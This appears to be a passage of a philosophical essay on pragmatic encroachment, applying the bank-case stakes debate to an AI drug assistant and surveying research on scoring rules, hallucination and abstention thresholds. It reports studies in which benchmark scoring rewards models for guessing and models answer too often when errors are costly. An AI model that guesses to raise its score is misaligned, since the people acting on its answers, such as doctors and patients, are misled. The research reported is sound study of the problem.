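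Francis and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Chandra Sripada and Stanley about a diner with a nut allergy. They found a small effect, but in a different pair of stories from the original. In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025) asked people from 17 populations in 11 countries both kinds of question. The stakes again made a difference only when people said how much evidence was needed. Porter and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about when to credit someone with knowledge don't match how they actually do it.

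Pinillos has since argued that the bank stories leave out what philosophers read into them. He added a sentence saying whether, given the stakes, it was appropriate for the couple to assume that the bank would be open. Of the people who passed his comprehension checks, 35 of 49 said that Bob knew in the low-stakes story, compared with 5 of 40 in the high-stakes one. The difference is very large, but the added sentence may do more than draw attention to the stakes. Readers who learn that Bob's evidence doesn't entitle him to assume that the bank will be open could easily conclude that the evidence is poor.

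The strongest recent evidence that stakes affect ordinary judgements comes from asking people whether they would take a claim back. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated an experiment by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, with 100 people in each condition. Participants imagined telling a colleague that they knew the bank would be open, and then getting a phone call from their partner. 7% took the claim back when the call was about something unrelated, 53% when they learned that missing the deposit would be a disaster, and 95% when they learned that another branch had stopped opening on Saturdays. In a second experiment, participants first chose whether to claim knowledge, which removed those who doubted the claim from the start. Of those who remained, 43% took it back after learning the stakes.

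Shurakov also tested claims about what someone else knows. Participants imagined saying that their colleague Peter knew the bank would be open, and then learned that their own deposit was urgent. Peter had no more to lose than before, but 61% took the claim back, compared with 11% after the unrelated call. Contextualism predicts this result, but it is hard to explain on Stanley's view, which holds that Peter's knowledge depends on Peter's own stakes.

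Shurakov thinks the results also seriously challenge purism. But participants were asked whether they stood by their claim, not whether it had been true. Telling a worried partner "Peter knows it will be open" encourages them to skip the queue, so a person might reasonably stop saying it while still thinking that Peter knows.

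## Whose costs set the standard when an AI system answers

The husband in the bank case forms the belief, acts on it, and suffers the loss if it is false. When a doctor asks an AI system about two drugs, the system answers and the doctor acts on the answer. If it is wrong, the patient bears most of the harm, and the company that deployed the system may have to pay damages. Anyone who thinks that stakes affect knowledge therefore has to say whose stakes count.

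### A radiation map and its reader

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) discuss the people who rely on AI systems. They want to improve computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of an opaque system's reliability justifies trust in it. Their main example is KIARA, a research project developing a robot to explore buildings that may contain a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material. The robot maps the radiation, and a police officer reads the map from a distance.

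The map's designers built it to detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something else. The map can also miss alpha or beta rays when gamma rays overlay them. An officer who knows these limits will be careful about an area that looks clear, but one who doesn't may send people in. The same map can therefore lead one officer to mostly true beliefs and another to many false ones. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability is a property of the whole process that produces a belief, including how the reader interprets the output.

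In the specialist clinic where 30% of questions concern rarely prescribed drugs, a pharmacist who believes every answer the drug assistant gives will be right about 93% of the time. One who believes only its answers about common drugs will be right about 98% of the time.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the rate of true beliefs required for reliability rises with the moral stakes. A false belief about the radiation could endanger emergency workers and the public, so the required rate is very high. False alarms and missed dangers may need separate limits, and it may matter whether errors fall more heavily on some social groups. People who vouch for the system also need to give fuller reasons when more is at stake.

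Schmidt and Blatt give no numerical threshold, so we can't use their argument to decide whether 97% is enough for a doctor. Their argument also depends on accepting pragmatic encroachment. They use the bank cases to make that view attractive and acknowledge that purists reject it, but they don't try to refute the purists.

Most police officers and doctors can't assess such a system themselves. Schmidt and Blatt think these officers and doctors must usually rely on certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against recognised standards. Developers would give the certifier a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the design choices behind them, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. The certifier would also have to check the training of the system's users, and could run something like a clinical trial.

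### One drug answer for a quiz player and a doctor

Schmidt and Blatt doubt that current language models have beliefs, so the knower in their argument is a person. Suppose instead that the knower is the drug assistant. Suppose also that it correctly believes that the two drugs interact, that this belief is safe, and that answers it recalls in this way are right 97% of the time. The verdicts below are inferences from these assumptions and pragmatic encroachment, and Schmidt and Blatt do not make them.

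Two people ask the assistant the same question. One is playing a quiz and will gain a point if the answer is right and lose a point if it is wrong, so the answer is worth acting on if it is more than 50% likely to be true. The other is a doctor whose patient takes the common drug and has a serious infection. The rarely prescribed drug is the best treatment, but she will prescribe a weaker alternative if the two drugs interact. If the assistant is right, the patient avoids unpleasant side effects. If it is wrong, the patient misses the best treatment for no reason and could die. Suppose this loss is 99 times the gain. The doctor should then act on the answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be true.

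If the user's stakes set the standard, the assistant knows that the drugs interact when it answers the quiz player, but not when it answers the doctor. The user's stakes have to include the patient's. Otherwise the assistant could know more when it advised a doctor who didn't care about her patients than when it advised one who did. Schmidt and Blatt's moral stakes avoid this problem, because they include harm to other people.

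The assistant may be unable to tell the two users apart if they type the same words, because the two conversations can have the same prompt, internal states and answer. On other accounts of knowledge too, a system can know something in one situation but not in another even though its internal states are the same, as with the robot whose sensor sticks in a hard frost. But the frost affects whether the robot's reading is correct, while the doctor's patient has no effect on whether the drugs interact.

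If the system's own stakes count, it is unclear what they are. Its weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a wrong answer doesn't normally change it. If it neither gains nor loses anything, b and c are both zero and the formula for the threshold gives 0/0, which is undefined. A defender of encroachment could then use a fixed standard, such as a probability well over half, and the assistant would know in both conversations. But if the assistant wants its users to do well, their losses matter to it too, and the verdicts on the two conversations may differ again.

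Third, the deployer's stakes might count. A company might lose a lawsuit over the doctor's patient but only annoy the quiz player. If the lawsuit would cost 99 times what a right answer earns, judging each answer separately gives the same verdicts as using the users' stakes. But a company often chooses one set of instructions and settings for everyone, so we might average its losses instead. Suppose a right answer always earns it 1, and a wrong one costs it 1 with a quiz player and 99 with a doctor. If 1% of the people asking are doctors, the average loss is 1.98 and the threshold is about 66%. If half are doctors, the average loss is 50 and the threshold is about 98%.

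| Whose stakes count | Answering the quiz player | Answering the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The user's, including the patient's | Knows | Does not know |
| The system's own, if it has none | Knows | Knows |
| The deployer's, for each answer | Knows | Does not know |
| The deployer's, averaged, with 1% doctors | Knows | Knows |
| The deployer's, averaged, with 50% doctors | Does not know | Does not know |

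Averaging stakes across users has a strange result, because the company could give the assistant knowledge in the doctor's conversation by attracting more quiz players, which would not help the doctor or her patient. A defender of encroachment would most naturally choose the user's stakes, including those of everyone the decision affects, because the original argument was about what someone may do on the basis of a belief.

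That choice affects what the knower can be. A single model may be answering both people at once, so if the model is the knower, it both knows and doesn't know that the drugs interact. Reed and DeRose raised the same problem about a person with two decisions to make. If each conversation is a separate knower, as on Beckmann and Butlin's view, there is no contradiction. But the contradiction arises again if the doctor uses the same conversation to play the quiz and to treat her patient.

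Contextualists don't have to choose among the system, the user and the deployer, because they can accept that the quiz player says something true when he says the assistant knows, and that the doctor also says something true when she says it doesn't.

### A scoring rule with the same threshold

AI researchers trying to stop language models from making things up have arrived at the same arithmetic. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks encourage guessing. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

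A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors.

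Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The rule is the threshold for action with b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t), since

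c/(b + c) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1/(1 − t)] = t

The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75, and 9 points when it is 0.9. The quiz player's situation corresponds to a penalty of 1 and the doctor's to 99. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) calculates that, in the worst case, letting a model that learns under this rule decline to answer reduces its average shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of at most 2 when t is 0.75 and at most 5 when t is 0.9.

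Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty for an error might reflect the harm it would do, but that this harm varies too much across problems, applications and users for such a penalty to be practical. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold t as long as the question states it. The rule therefore leaves open whose costs should set t.

The rule also doesn't tell us what the model knows. A model can follow it and still give a false answer, because the rule depends on the chance of being right. The rule can also require a blind guess, which isn't knowledge even if it turns out to be right. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with four options, and in one of its settings a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1. Picking an option at random scores 0.25 points on average (0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1). If refusing earns nothing, a model with no idea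 of the answer should guess.

A defender of encroachment can reply that the threshold is only one condition on knowledge. Truth rules out the false answer, and belief rules out the blind guess. But the objection about the cost of checking applies here too, because the threshold for answering also depends on what happens if the model says nothing. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, include a cost C for refusing a question that has an answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs L, the model should answer when

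p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

With L = 9, the threshold is 90% if refusing carries no penalty and 70% if it carries a penalty of 2. An assistant that is right 80% of the time should therefore decline when the user can easily ask a pharmacist, but may have to answer when nobody else is available. If this threshold were also the standard for knowledge, whether the assistant knows that two drugs interact could depend on whether the pharmacy is open.

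### Whether models decline more when errors cost more

Several experiments have tested whether models follow such rules. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions from three benchmarks in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could decline. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. With 1 point for each correct answer, a model that answered everything and got 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question at the highest penalty, compared with 0 for always declining.

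In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models responded more strongly to the stated scoring rule. The experiment put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how much credit they would get for declining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty for errors. The models declined more often as this credit, t, rose from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With a 1-point penalty for errors, telling the models about the scoring raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

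The two experiments used different questions, different instructions and at least some different models, so it is hard to say why only one showed a clear response. In both, the models answered far too often when the stakes of an error were high.

Training has a larger effect than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, 11.4% of the answers were wrong and the model almost never declined. With a penalty of 10, 2.75% were wrong, but the model declined 34% of the time. They also trained a single copy on varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. This copy's rate of declining differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties. The separate copies had learned to be cautious in general, which would suit the doctor but not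 the quiz player.

In ordinary use, nobody tells the model what an error would cost, which makes its task harder. Lei and colleagues tested this case with 15,000 questions. A model should refuse half of them because, for example, they contain a false premise or leave out essential information. Language models estimated the cost of an error on each question by comparing questions in groups of four. On a sample of 1,500, their ranking correlated at 0.71 with a ranking by people.

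Four models then answered with no added instruction, with a simple hint about refusing, or with an instruction to assess the risk of each question first. Their scores, which run from 0 to 1 and take the costs into account, were:

| | No added instruction | Hint about refusing | Assess the risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
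| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Assessing the risk helped more than the simple hint in only one of the four models. Greater ability didn't guarantee a better score either. In the main comparison of 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and scored 0.73, while Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and scored 0.82. Gemini was much better at refusing the questions it should have refused.

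### The purist's description

A purist would say that the assistant has the same evidence and the same reliability in both conversations, so either it knows in both that the drugs interact or it knows in neither. The stakes determine whether it should answer, whether it should add a warning, and whether the doctor should check. On this view, a model that declines more often when the stakes are higher is more cautious, but it doesn't know any less.

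Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, report results that fit this description, although they don't discuss purism. They asked GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence in its answers. They then repeated the questions, telling the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose. Its original confidence still helped predict which questions it declined, and had about as much influence as the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the models' rule for answering and left their underlying confidence largely unchanged.

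In a separate test on Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. This is good evidence that confidence affects whether a model answers.

The evidence that the threshold doesn't change the models' confidence is weaker. Kumaran and colleagues took their main measure of confidence before the models had seen any threshold, so it can't show directly whether confidence changed afterwards. The probabilities that GPT-4o gave to its answers during the threshold test did reflect the instruction. The researchers think those probabilities show a decision the model had already made, which is plausible but hard to prove. The instruction also stated a threshold rather than a cost, and all four models are now old.

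If a model's confidence stays the same when the stakes change, that doesn't refute pragmatic encroachment, because the husband in the bank case is equally confident in both versions. The experiments can show how stakes affect a model's confidence and its willingness to answer, but purists and their opponents can agree about both effects.

They can also agree about most of what Schmidt and Blatt recommend. A purist can accept that the reader is part of the process, that most users need certifiers, and that a certifier should demand a higher rate of true beliefs for dangerous uses. For the purist, that higher rate is a condition for approving the system, not for knowledge. A certifier on either side could approve the drug assistant for quizzes and reject it for prescribing.
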